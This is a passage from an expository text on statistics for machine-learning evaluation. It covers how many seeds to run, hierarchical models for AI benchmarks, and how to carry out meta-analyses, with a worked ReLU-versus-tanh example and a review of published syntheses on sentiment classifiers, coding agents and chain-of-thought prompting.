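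K = √(S/P × w/r)

Extra seeds are worthwhile when results vary a lot between seeds or programs take a long time to write. In this study, producing and checking a program took about 2.6 times as long as running a seed under the bounded procedure, and 3.7 times as long under the agentic one. One seed per program was the best choice, because two would have been better only at ratios above about 13 and 9.5, respectively. If a human programmer took 40 hours to write each implementation and a run took one hour, the variances from the bounded procedure would give K ≈ 2.5, or two to three seeds per program.

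The numbers apply to one family of language models, four kinds of idea, and small classification tasks that run without a GPU. S would be much larger and the best K higher in deep reinforcement learning, where the random seed alone can change the outcome.

### Hierarchical models for AI evaluations

Tests of AI agents can be so expensive that researchers have only a few attempts per task. A hierarchical model improves the estimate for each group of tasks by using results from similar groups, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose an agent solves 3 of 10 tasks on a new benchmark, while its true scores on similar benchmarks average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The score of 30% has a sampling variance of 210 squared points, and the variance between benchmarks is 100. The hierarchical estimate gives the new score a weight of 100/(100 + 210), or 0.32, and the 60% average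 the remaining weight, for an estimate of 50%. If the score of 30% came from 1,000 tasks, its weight would be 0.98 and the estimate 31%.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has released software for such analyses. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the software and recommends it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The user provides the result of each attempt, labelled by model, task and subject area. The user also provides a prior, which is how plausible they consider different values before seeing the data. The software returns a range of plausible values for each model, area and setting.

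In their last example, four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, with about ten attempts per task and setting. Models tended to either pass every attempt at a task or fail every one. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted this pattern better than one that didn't. More reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but it helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

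Critics of Bayesian methods object that the choice of prior is subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a stated prior is open to criticism, and that researchers can check what results it implies before seeing the data. Their first example shows why that check is necessary. They estimated the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as 47% on coding questions and 84% on reasoning questions, a gap of 1.8 in log-odds. Yet their prior gave a 95% probability that the standard deviation between subject areas was below 0.2, or about 5 percentage points for a model that is right half the time. The data outweighed this assumption because there were thousands of questions, but with only ten per area, the same prior would have removed most of the gap between the two estimates.

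They also conclude that two models perform the same if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is unsafe. If two models each solve 5 of 10 tasks, their intervals are identical, but the interval for the difference between them runs from about −38 to 38 percentage points, far too wide to pass an equivalence test.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that evaluators state their statistical assumptions. NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. The usual standard error suits generalised accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy, because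 it includes error from the choice of questions even though the questions are fixed.

NIST researchers tested a mixed-effects model for right-or-wrong answers, using results from 22 language models. It gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. It also separated differences between questions from inconsistency in repeated answers to the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. Their answers to each question were more consistent on the table-reading task, while the questions differed less from one another on the logical-fallacy task. An evaluator with money for more attempts would probably gain more from adding new questions to the table-reading task and from collecting repeated answers on the logical-fallacy task.

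Hierarchical models usually need labels showing which questions belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, instead group questions automatically by similar wording. On four security tests, they estimated that treating every question as independent overstated the number of independent questions by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their method assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every question in a group. This assumption fails if a small change in wording makes a question much harder.

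### Too few levels, or an unrepresentative choice

Variance components are hard to estimate when a source has only a few levels, such as two scaffolds or three values of λ. If the effects are normally distributed and measured without error, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate with three levels, and from 0.4 to 32 times with two. With ten levels, it is 0.7 to 1.8 times. Adding tasks or seeds doesn't help, because it only makes the estimated effects of the same two or three levels more precise.

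This objection applies fully to the leaderboard results, because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well rankings agree between two scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.15, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.58. They used priors to stabilise such estimates and fitted a joint model to all nine benchmarks, but with so little data, the prior strongly influences the results. The broad finding that the models' ranking is less reliable than the ranking of complete systems is safer than any single figure. With so few scaffolds, a researcher can also report the ranking under each one so readers can see whether it changes.

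Missing combinations cause a related problem. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 language models from a public leaderboard and attributed about 9% of the variation in scores to who submitted the model, more than to its architecture. Few contributors submit models of every type, so the researchers treat the complex interactions as descriptive only. They also warn that the 9% is not a causal effect of the contributors, because it includes unrecorded differences in training and documentation.

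A more basic objection is that the results depend on which configurations the researcher sampled. A random-effects model treats those configurations as random draws from a larger population, but researchers don't choose scaffolds or learning rates that way. On the agent leaderboard, most benchmarks had one general-purpose scaffold and one or more designed for that benchmark, so the estimated scaffold effects may not apply to a choice between two general-purpose scaffolds. Hagmann and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed way to set hyperparameter ranges, or even to distinguish a hyperparameter from a fixed part of a method's design.

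Testing a single configuration is open to the same objection, because that configuration is also a choice, and readers can't see what the alternatives would have given. It is better to publish the score for every configuration. Readers of the summarisation experiment could then leave out λ = 0.1 and check whether the baseline still wins. They can seldom do this with published studies by different teams, which differ in many choices at once and usually report only one configuration each.

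## Pooling results from different studies

Teams that study the same technique usually choose different datasets, networks and code. A meta-analysis combines their results to estimate the technique's average effect and how much the effect varies between studies.

### The case for meta-analysis

Henderson and Brunskill begin by noting that the phrase "machine learning" appeared in about 106,000 works put online in 2017. Nobody can read everything even in one popular subfield, so researchers overlook relevant methods, fail to compare their own with them, and sometimes reinvent them. Engineers who need a dependable technique for a high-stakes product can't easily tell which ones have worked consistently.

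Medical researchers faced this problem much earlier. Henderson and Brunskill trace pooling to 1904, when Simpson and Karl Pearson combined several sets of observations on typhoid inoculation because some were too small to use alone. They also cite Ronald Fisher, a founder of significance testing, who thought other laboratories should confirm an interesting result with similar experiments.

They recommend meta-analysis for narrow questions about how algorithms perform on data, and don't expect it to settle broad disputes, such as whether deep learning is too limited to carry the field forward. Machine learning has plenty of evidence on the narrow questions because many teams run the same baselines. A reviewer could collect every published score for one baseline and measure how much the scores vary between implementations, which would indicate how easy the algorithm is to implement correctly.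 The reviewer could also see how the scores depend on the dataset and the hyperparameters. These scores would probably understate what the baseline can do, since most of the teams that ran it wanted to beat it.

Their main question is whether batch normalisation helps and by how much, which concerns a technique rather than a whole algorithm. Many papers include an ablation study, in which researchers remove one component of a system and measure the change in performance. Each ablation covers only a few networks, usually in one codebase. A meta-analysis of many ablations could show whether the gain holds in other settings, and which settings nobody has tested.

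A single paper can rarely show that a result holds across codebases. If several teams write their own code from a published description and get similar gains, the description was probably complete enough, and the gain does not depend on a quirk of one program. This is true only if the teams worked separately, because teams that use the same library are all testing the same implementation.

Henderson and Brunskill also expect practical benefits. Newcomers could look up the measured effect of a technique, and researchers could stop using compute on a baseline that a review had found to be weak. If a review were inconclusive, researchers would learn early that the field's experiments or reports were inadequate.

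They concede that meta-analyses in other fields have drawn criticism for biased samples of studies, vague inclusion criteria, wrong inferences about significance and improper combination of results. They reply that these are faults of "execution rather than idea". They also consider the objection that the field already has such studies, such as Melis and colleagues' re-evaluation of language models. They answer that those researchers ran new experiments of their own choosing and did not select earlier studies by a systematic rule. They consider such work equally valuable but think it addresses a slightly different problem.

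The reply about execution is fair for vague criteria and wrong formulas, which a careful reviewer can avoid. It is less convincing when the original studies are at fault, because no reviewer can extract a standard deviation that nobody recorded. Henderson and Brunskill proposed meta-analysis but did not carry one out, so they did not have to deal with such gaps.

### From a question to a set of results

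The most detailed instructions come from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) begin *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, their chapter in the Cochrane handbook, with a section called "Do not start here!" They warn that the statistics can mislead badly if reviewers have not first decided on the question, the search and the rules for including studies.

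A medical question specifies a population, an intervention, a comparator and an outcome. For batch normalisation, the population might be image classifiers trained from scratch, the intervention a network with batch normalisation, the comparator the same network without it, and the outcome accuracy on new images. Reviewers use these parts to write their inclusion rules before they see the results. Cochrane (2024) counts this practice among the features that distinguish a systematic review from a narrative one.

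Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, followed this procedure for programs that classify the sentiment of Twitter posts. They searched three databases and recorded how many papers remained after each step:

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search of Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar | 411 |
| Remove duplicates, books, papers not in English and similar items | 365 |
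| Read the abstracts, each author separately | 87 |
| Remove papers from journals with signs of predatory publishing | 71 |
| Read the full papers | 20 |

Rohde and colleagues directly pooled the 195 accuracy scores in the 20 papers, so they estimated how accurate such programs are on average. To learn whether one method beats another, reviewers must instead calculate the difference between the methods within each study and pool those differences. Otherwise a method that researchers happened to test on easy data would look better than it is.

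For each comparison, the reviewers extract each method's mean, standard deviation and number of runs. In machine learning, they should also record what varied between runs, which dataset and code the researchers used, how much they tuned each method, whether they ran the baseline or copied an earlier score, and whether they invented the winning method. The reviewers then convert each comparison into an effect size, such as Hedges' g, and calculate its variance.

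### The calculation

Let gᵢ be the effect size from study i, vᵢ its variance and k the number of studies. The simplest pooled estimate is the inverse-variance mean, which gives each study a weight of wᵢ = 1/vᵢ:

M = Σwᵢgᵢ / Σwᵢ

A study with a standard error of 0.5 therefore has four times the weight of one with a standard error of 1.0. This is a fixed-effect analysis, and its confidence interval normally assumes that every study has the same true effect and that the results differ only by chance.

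Cochran's Q measures how far the results disagree:

Q = Σwᵢ(gᵢ − M)²

If the true effects are all equal, Q should be about k − 1. Any excess suggests heterogeneity, which means that the true effects differ. Reviewers report it in two ways:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

I² is the share of the variation between results that comes from heterogeneity rather than sampling error. τ² is the variance of the true effects, so τ is their standard deviation, in the same units as g. Both I² and τ² are set to zero if the formula gives a negative number. I² depends on the size of the studies. If each study had ten times as many runs, sampling error would shrink and I² would rise, even though the true effects varied exactly as before.

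A random-effects model adds τ² to each study's variance. The weights become wᵢ* = 1/(vᵢ + τ²), and the pooled mean and its standard error are

M* = Σwᵢ*gᵢ / Σwᵢ*

SE = 1/√Σwᵢ*

The extra τ² makes the weights more equal, so small studies count for relatively more than in a fixed-effect analysis. The result estimates the average of the true effects, and its interval becomes narrow if there are many studies, however much those effects differ. A prediction interval shows their range:

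M* ± t√(τ² + SE²)

Deeks and colleagues take t from a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The interval gives a range for the true effect in a new study similar to the others.

The formula for τ², known as the DerSimonian–Laird estimate, is easy to calculate but not the most accurate. It treats each vᵢ as known, although the reviewers have only an estimate of it. *Estimation of heterogeneity variance based on a generalized Q statistic in meta‐analysis* (2023) attributes the method's shortcomings to this assumption. The problem matters for machine learning because a variance estimated from five runs is imprecise. Cochrane's software now uses restricted maximum likelihood by default instead.

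### A worked example: ReLU against tanh

Henderson and colleagues compared ReLU and tanh activation functions in the policy network for eight combinations of algorithm and code. The table covers their results on HalfCheetah, where each average comes from five runs. A positive g means ReLU did better, and the weights come from the random-effects model.

| Algorithm and code | tanh | ReLU | g | Variance of g | Weight |
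|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original | 1,939 | 3,041 | 2.95 | 0.76 | 10% |
| TRPO, rllab | 834 | 784 | −0.06 | 0.33 | 13% |
| TRPO, Baselines | 205 | 1,045 | 1.71 | 0.47 | 12% |
| PPO, Baselines | 2,201 | 2,971 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 13% |
| DDPG, Baselines | 5,325 | 4,198 | −0.96 | 0.37 | 13% |
| DDPG, Gu and others | 1,638 | 2,771 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 13% |
| DDPG, rllab | 1,311 | 1,573 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 13% |
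| ACKTR, Baselines | 2,621 | 2,160 | −0.64 | 0.35 | 13% |

The calculation runs as follows:

1. The weights 1/vᵢ add up to 20.6, and the fixed-effect mean is 0.41.
2. Q is 22.1, compared with an expected value of 7 if the true effects were equal. The p-value is about 0.002, which is strong evidence that the effects differ.
3. I² is (22.1 − 7)/22.1, or 68%.
4. τ² is (22.1 − 7)/17.9 = 0.84, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.92.
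5. With the new weights, the random-effects mean is 0.53 and its standard error 0.39. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.24 to 1.31.
6. The prediction interval runs from −1.8 to 2.9. Some analysts use k − 2 degrees of freedom, which gives −1.9 to 3.0.

ReLU has a moderate advantage on average, but the data are also compatible with no average advantage or a slight disadvantage. The wide prediction interval is more useful to someone choosing an activation function, because it shows that ReLU could improve results a great deal or make them much worse. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, suggest also reporting the share of comparable studies in which one would expect a benefit. If the true effects are normally distributed with the estimated mean and spread, ReLU would be better in about 72% of comparable studies.

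Neither the algorithm nor the code explains the pattern. TRPO gained a lot from ReLU in two codebases and nothing in rllab, while DDPG did worse with ReLU in Baselines and better in the code by Gu and others. The four Baselines results range from −0.96 to 1.71. With only eight results, a reviewer who kept looking would almost certainly find some characteristic that separates the gains from the losses by chance. Deeks and colleagues advise choosing a few possible explanations in advance and treating any others only as ideas for new studies. They add that quoting an average may itself be misleading if results point in different directions.

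Small changes to the analysis move the result somewhat. The interval in step 5 ignores the uncertainty in τ². The Hartung–Knapp method, which Cochrane suggests in its software for a case like this, widens the interval to between −0.48 and 1.55. Leaving out the original TRPO code halves the mean to 0.27. Deeks and colleagues consider it unwise to exclude a study because of its result, but recommend reporting the analysis with and without an outlier.

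Two entries in the published table may also be errors. For the DDPG code by Gu and others, the tanh score and its standard error are identical to those for a network of a different size. Without that row, the mean is 0.51. ACKTR's default network used tanh, but its default score matches the column for ELU, another activation function, not the one for tanh. Using the default score for tanh would lower the mean to 0.49. Neither correction changes the conclusion.

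Since all eight rows report return on the same task, a reviewer could also pool the raw differences. This gives a random-effects mean of 368 points in favour of ReLU, with an interval from about −150 to 890. The raw mean is easier to interpret and avoids a distortion in g. ReLU added 1,102 points to the original TRPO code and 1,133 to DDPG in the code by Gu and others, but the values of g are 2.95 and 0.79 because the DDPG runs varied about four times as much. Deeks and colleagues recommend standardised differences mainly for studies that measure the outcome on different scales.

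### Why these are not eight studies

The example shows how to do the arithmetic, but its results lack the independence that makes a meta-analysis valuable. One team ran all the experiments, with the same task, simulator, training length and scoring rule. A mistake in any of these would affect every row, and adding rows would not reveal it. Four rows use code from Baselines and two use code from rllab, so a bug in either could affect more than one result.

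All the experiments also used the same five seeds, and the variances above ignore any correlation this creates within a row. Any such correlation may matter little between codebases, because the same seed may not produce the same random draws in different programs.

If the errors in different rows were correlated, the confidence interval would be too narrow, as it is with runs that share a hyperparameter search. Eight equally precise results whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would estimate the average only as precisely as about 3.3 independent ones.

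The prediction interval therefore applies to another algorithm or codebase that the same team might have tested on HalfCheetah, but not to other tasks. For example, ACKTR scored higher with tanh than with ReLU on HalfCheetah, but on Hopper it scored 1,608 with tanh and 2,835 with ReLU.

### Missing and ambiguous standard deviations

A paper that reports one run per method provides an effect but no variance between runs, so the reviewer can't calculate its weight or a standardised difference. Leaving out all such papers discards evidence and may bias the pooled result if careful teams tend to find smaller gains.

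Medical reviewers sometimes borrow a standard deviation from a similar study when a study doesn't report its own. According to Cochrane, the consequences depend on which type of effect size is pooled. For example, if a study found a gain of one point with a true standard deviation of 1.0, and the reviewer borrows a value of 2.0, the standardised difference falls from 1.0 to 0.5. A raw difference would stay at one point, but the study would get too little weight. Cochrane advises against borrowing when most of the studies lack standard deviations, which rules it out for many questions in machine learning. In those cases, the reviewer can ask the original teams for their scores, rerun some of the methods, or describe the results without pooling them.

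An unlabelled ± can distort a meta-analysis more than a missing one. If a reviewer mistook the standard errors reported by Henderson and colleagues for standard deviations, every d would be about 2.2 times too large. In the ReLU example, the random-effects mean would rise from 0.53 to 1.13 and I² from 68% to 87%, so both the benefit and the disagreement between results would look much greater than they are. Deeks and colleagues cite this mistake as a reason to recheck the data whenever heterogeneity looks severe.

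### Copied baselines and shared test sets

Suppose ten papers each test a new training method of the same general kind against one baseline, and all of them copy the baseline's score from the same older paper. Each new method's score has a standard error of 0.5 points, as does the copied score, so each difference has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If a reviewer treats the ten differences as independent, the pooled standard error is √(0.5/10) = 0.22.

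But every difference contains the same error in the baseline's score, and averaging does not reduce it. The true standard error is √(0.25 + 0.25/10) = 0.52, more than twice as large. A hundred papers would only bring it down to 0.50. If the old baseline runs happened to score a point too low, the pooled gain would be a point too high on average.

The shared error also makes the papers appear to agree. It shifts all the differences by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the spread between them, yet Q is calculated as if that spread reflected the full variance of 0.5. In this example, the true gains could vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and Q would still average 9, its expected value for ten studies with no heterogeneity.

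The same problem arises in medicine when a trial compares several treatments with one control group. Cochrane warns against entering the control group more than once and lists five alternatives:

- combine the treatments into one group, which it recommends in most situations;
- keep one comparison and leave out the rest, which loses information and lets reviewers choose by result;
- divide the control group among the comparisons, which removes only part of the correlation;
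- keep all the comparisons and include their correlation in the calculation;
- use a network meta-analysis, which compares all the treatments in a single model.

These methods work well for a machine-learning paper that compares three versions of a technique with one set of baseline runs. If ten papers copied the same baseline result, the reviewer must first trace it to its source. The reviewer can then include the correlation between those papers' comparisons in the model, or restrict the main analysis to papers that ran the baseline themselves.

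Adding papers that share a test set can't remove the error that comes from the choice of questions, just as adding runs can't. Reviewers should therefore count benchmarks as well as papers, because thirty papers on two benchmarks contain only two samples of questions.

Rohde and colleagues used a three-level model to account for dependence among scores from the same paper, since one paper supplied as many as 39 of their 195 scores. The model treats each score as the sum of the overall average, a deviation for the paper, a deviation for the particular result, and sampling error. This prevents a paper from outweighing the others merely by reporting more scores. However, the model treats different papers as independent, so it doesn't account for a test set or baseline score that several papers share. A reviewer would need to add another random effect for the benchmark and specify the correlation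 that a copied score creates.

### Different metrics

One paper may report accuracy, another perplexity and a third the return of a trained agent. Reviewers need to reverse the sign of measures for which lower is better, and then put the results on a common scale. Even results in the same unit may not be comparable. Rohde and colleagues found that accuracy was the most commonly reported measure in their field but often misleading, because it depends on the number of classes and their balance. If 90% of posts are positive, a program that labels everything positive is 90% accurate. Sertkan and colleagues similarly argue that nDCG, a common score for search rankings, has no meaningful average across test sets.

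Standardising the differences removes the units, but the result still depends on which source of variation the standard deviation measures. Deeks and colleagues describe a way to combine right-or-wrong outcomes with continuous ones by multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, or about 0.55. An increase in accuracy from 80% to 84% has an odds ratio of 1.31, which converts to a standardised difference of 0.15. A paper that reports the same increase over several seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, gives a standardised difference of 4. Pooling the two values would make identical gains look heterogeneous, and the average would mostly reflect how many papers used each kind of standard deviation.

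The safest course is to pool only results that share a metric and a source of variation, and to analyze the rest separately. Rohde and colleagues also ask researchers to publish a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a program gave each label to items of each true class. From that table, a reviewer can calculate the same measure, such as accuracy or the F1-score, for every study.

### Weak baselines

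Poorly tuned baselines inflate reported gains, and pooling can't remove an error that is in the same direction in every study. If fifty papers each overstate a gain by two points, the pooled gain is also two points too high, with a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

A random-effects model does not solve this. Deeks and colleagues point out that its average is right only if the biases in different studies cancel, which they consider unlikely. They would be especially unlikely to cancel in machine learning, where nearly all inventors want their own method to win.

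Reviewers can look for comparisons in which the researchers had no favourite. A paper that introduces method C often reports A and B as baselines, and its authors have little reason to care which baseline is better. Pooling the comparisons of A and B from many such papers should give a fairer estimate than pooling those from the papers that introduced A, although researchers may still have spent more effort on whichever baseline was the stronger rival.

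The reviewers can also compare the gains that inventors report with those that other teams find. They should test the difference between the two groups directly instead of checking which group's result is significant. They can use meta-regression, which predicts each study's effect from its characteristics, to relate the gain to a numerical characteristic such as the number of tuning trials for the baseline. Deeks and colleagues generally advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies. Analyzing the effect of tuning also requires papers to report their tuning budgets, and many don't.

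### Selective publication

Researchers may not publish experiments in which a new method fails, or may report only the benchmarks on which it wins. Suppose a technique has no effect, many teams test it with the same precision, and only those with a significant gain publish. The published gains would average 2.3 standard errors, so a meta-analysis would show a clear benefit. The published results would also agree closely, because they would all lie just above the threshold. Their standard deviation would be about a third of a standard error, I² would be zero, and the reviewers might take this agreement as a sign of reliability.

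A funnel plot is the usual check for missing studies. It shows each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Small studies should scatter widely and evenly around the average, while large ones should lie close to it. If small studies with poor results are missing, one side of the funnel looks empty. Their absence biases the random-effects mean more than the fixed-effect mean, because the random-effects mean gives small studies more weight.

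Sterne, Sutton and colleagues caution in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* that asymmetry should not be equated with publication bias, because it has several other possible causes. In machine learning, small studies might use easier tasks on which a technique really helps more. Hedges' g can also create asymmetry on its own when there are few runs, because its variance includes the square of the effect. In the ReLU example, the original TRPO code has the largest effect and the largest variance, although it had five runs per setting like all the others. Plotting the effects against the number of runs avoids this problem, but only if that number differs between studies.

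Reviewers can learn more by looking for the missing results. *ROB-ME*, by Page, Sterne and colleagues, provides a tool for judging the risk of bias from missing evidence, and Cochrane (2021) uses it to consider both unpublished studies and results missing from published ones. For machine learning, the search could include preprints, theses, workshop papers, public code repositories and leaderboard submissions. A reviewer can also compare the benchmarks in a paper with those in its code. If the code evaluates eight datasets and the paper reports five, the reviewer should ask the authors for the three missing results or, if the code allows it, run those evaluations.

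## What pooled studies of machine learning have found

Few published syntheses of machine-learning results are full meta-analyses, in which reviewers select studies by fixed rules and weight their effect sizes by precision. More often, researchers collect published scores and compare them less formally. Some of these informal comparisons have given clearer answers than the formal meta-analyses.

### Two formal analyses

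The study of Twitter sentiment classifiers by Rohde and colleagues follows the procedure closely. Its pooled accuracy is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 75% to 85%. Differences between papers account for about 71% of the variation and differences between results in the same paper for about 29%, so sampling error accounts for almost none of it.

The published variances imply a much wider prediction interval for the average accuracy in a new paper, from about 52% to 97%. Someone who gets 75% on a new dataset therefore can't use the pooled figure to judge whether that is good.

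In a meta-regression, three characteristics (the type of program, the language of the posts and the number of sentiment categories) accounted for 34% of the variance between papers. Converted back to accuracy, the predictions are 87% for a classical program that sorts English posts into two categories and 94% for a neural network on the same task. With three or ten categories, the prediction for the classical program falls to 75%. The task thus matters more than the program, and the pooled 80% depends on which tasks researchers chose. An earlier meta-analysis of 217 publications, which Rohde and colleagues cite, found an average of 78%. Because the tasks vary so much, the agreement between the two averages is weak evidence that either applies to a new dataset.

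The advantage of neural networks is a more useful finding than the average. Its estimate is also much more precise than those for language and categories, probably because many papers tested several programs on the same posts. The result doesn't cover large language models, because the papers predate their wide use.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, applied the same statistics to AI agents that fix software bugs. They asked whether behaviour that accompanies success in one agent also accompanies it in others. They used 64,380 public attempts at the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The attempts came from 126 configurations, each pairing a language model with one of 43 frameworks (the scaffolds of the agent leaderboard discussed earlier). They treated each configuration as a study and compared its successful attempts with its failures.

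For numerical features, the effect size is the rank-biserial correlation, r = 2P − 1, where P is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt has a lower value than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. For the number of turns an agent takes, r is 0.32, so the successful attempt takes fewer turns about 66% of the time. The table gives four of the 13 features, each measured in 119 configurations.

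| Feature of an attempt | Pooled r | Configurations with positive and negative r | I² | Variance explained by framework | Variance explained by model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.320 | 111 and 4 | 91% | 64% | 10% |
| Share of errors soon followed by another | 0.046 | 76 and 13 | 45% | 44% | 21% |
| Share of turns with an error | 0.006 | 47 and 48 | 69% | 36% | 26% |
| Share of actions that run tests | −0.036 | 29 and 55 | 76% | 34% | 32% |

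The I² of 69% is better evidence of real disagreement between configurations than the split of 47 to 48 that Ma and colleagues emphasise, because noise alone would produce an even split if the true effect were zero everywhere. With about 500 attempts per configuration, this I² implies that the true values of r have a standard deviation of roughly 0.08. In nearly all configurations, then, a successful attempt has a lower error rate than a failed one between 42% and 58% of the time. Ma and colleagues conclude that the same error rate can have opposite meanings in different agents. The direction of the effect does vary, but the error rate is a poor predictor of success in almost every agent.

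Ma and colleagues also tested whether the framework or the model family explains the disagreement, using a separate meta-regression for each. The shares of variance explained are not directly comparable, because a regression on 43 frameworks can fit far more noise than one on six model families. When they shuffled the framework labels at random, the labels still explained 33% of the variance on average. For seven of the 13 features, the real labels explained more than the level that shuffled labels reach only 5% of the time.

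For the number of turns, a rough correction for the number of categories lowers the share explained by the framework from 64% to about 45%, and the share explained by the model family from 10% to 6%. For repeated errors, the corrected shares are about 14% for the framework and 18% for the model family. For the proportion of actions that run tests, only the model family explained more than would be expected by chance. The framework therefore explains much of why the length of an attempt predicts success better in some agents than in others, but the evidence doesn't support a general claim that frameworks matter more than models.

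This study applies the calculations of a random-effects meta-analysis to raw data from one benchmark, so it doesn't combine separate studies. All the configurations ran on the same tasks. Agents probably take more turns on hard tasks and fail them more often, so the link between short attempts and success doesn't show that limiting an agent's turns would help.

### When step-by-step prompting helps

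In chain-of-thought prompting, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, screened 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences to examine which tasks benefit from it. They found 110 papers that compared chain-of-thought prompts with prompts for a direct answer. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons, and the effect size was the raw difference in score.

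| Type of task | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 |
| All other types | 0.7 |

Sprague and colleagues call this a quantitative meta-analysis, but it meets only part of the definition. They searched for papers and used rules to select them. However, they averaged the results by paper without weighting them by precision, and they reported no I² or τ². The raw differences also mix several metrics.

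These gaps matter less here than they would if the results were close, because a gain of 12 points in one group and less than one in another is hard to attribute to the choice of weights. Each comparison also holds the model and dataset fixed, so the differences between datasets that dominate the sentiment study largely cancel. Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, up to 95% of the gain came from questions that had an equals sign in their text or in the model's output.

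A later synthesis, *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to collect 18,127 results for four commercial models from 1,737 papers. It also found the largest gains from chain-of-thought in mathematics and symbolic reasoning. The two collections cover overlapping periods and probably share some papers, so the agreement is better evidence for the extraction method than for the finding. Park and colleagues also found that worked examples in the prompt helped with coding and with tasks that involve images, but did little for mathematics. The gain from chain-of-thought was about the same with and without examples.

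Both results are now partly out of date. Sprague and colleagues noted in 2024 that systems such as ChatGPT already wrote out their steps on reasoning problems by default. Park and colleagues left out models trained specifically to reason, such as OpenAI's o1, because few papers had tested them yet. Neither synthesis shows how much today's reasoning models gain from their longer answers.

### Whether reused test sets mislead

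Thousands of papers report scores on the same few public test sets, and researchers keep the methods that score well. If 1,000 methods all had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors on a test of 10,000 questions, their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the best would score about 81.3% by luck. In theory, the best score can be inflated much more if researchers use each score to design the next method.

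In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues looked for this effect on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Teams see their scores on one part of the test data during a competition, and the organisers use another part for the final ranking. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), the study covered a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the ranking shown during a competition was also a very good guide to the final one, even though thousands of teams can enter a single competition.

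The Kaggle study re-analyzed many competitions and mainly found that their results consistently agree. Other researchers reached similar conclusions about well-known tests such as MNIST and ImageNet. One likely reason is that competing models get many of the same questions wrong, so luck affects their scores in similar ways and influences the ranking less than in the example above.

Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Are We Learning Yet?* that most of the evidence for this result comes from classification, and that tests where a model predicts a quantity may suffer more from reuse. Reuse is also a different problem from contamination, in which test examples get into the training data. The paper cites a finding that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100 had duplicates in its training set, and that accuracy fell by as much as 14% in relative terms after researchers removed the duplicates.

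A hyperparameter search can pick the setting that looks best on the validation data, which researchers set aside for choosing settings, even though another setting it tried would do better on new data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) re-analysed results from several earlier studies and found this problem in about 40% of searches. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that tuning directly on the test set is common, and that no earlier study had isolated its effect when every competing model is tuned that way. The Kaggle result therefore doesn't show whether rankings remain valid under that practice.

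### Fields whose results would not combine

Pruning removes parameters from a neural network to make it smaller. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected results from 81 papers and pruned hundreds of models themselves. Their clearest finding was that the field lacked standard benchmarks and metrics, so they could hardly compare techniques or tell how much progress the field had made in three decades. They call the paper a meta-analysis, but it does not pool the results to estimate which technique works best.

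Blalock and colleagues (2020) released ShrinkBench, a software framework for standardized testing of pruning methods. Three years later, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* that researchers still had not settled what counts as a fair comparison, and that several papers had used severely suboptimal hyperparameters. Shared benchmarks make scores comparable only if researchers also agree on how to train and tune the networks.

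Liao and colleagues found similar problems across machine learning when they reviewed 107 papers on how particular subfields evaluate their methods. They sorted the failures into two groups. Failures of internal validity, such as weak baselines or faulty test data, undermine a result on its own benchmark. Failures of external validity occur when a gain on the benchmark doesn't carry over to related tasks.

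Some of the failures are large compared with the gains papers claim. In machine translation, the software settings for computing BLEU, a common score, can together change a result by up to 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one leaderboard differed by 0.14. In information retrieval, one of the papers found that a method from 2004 outperformed every neural approach developed through 2019.

The review has no effect sizes to pool. It shows that the same failures recur in many subfields, but it doesn't show how common they are, because researchers are more likely to write a critical survey of a subfield where they suspect problems.

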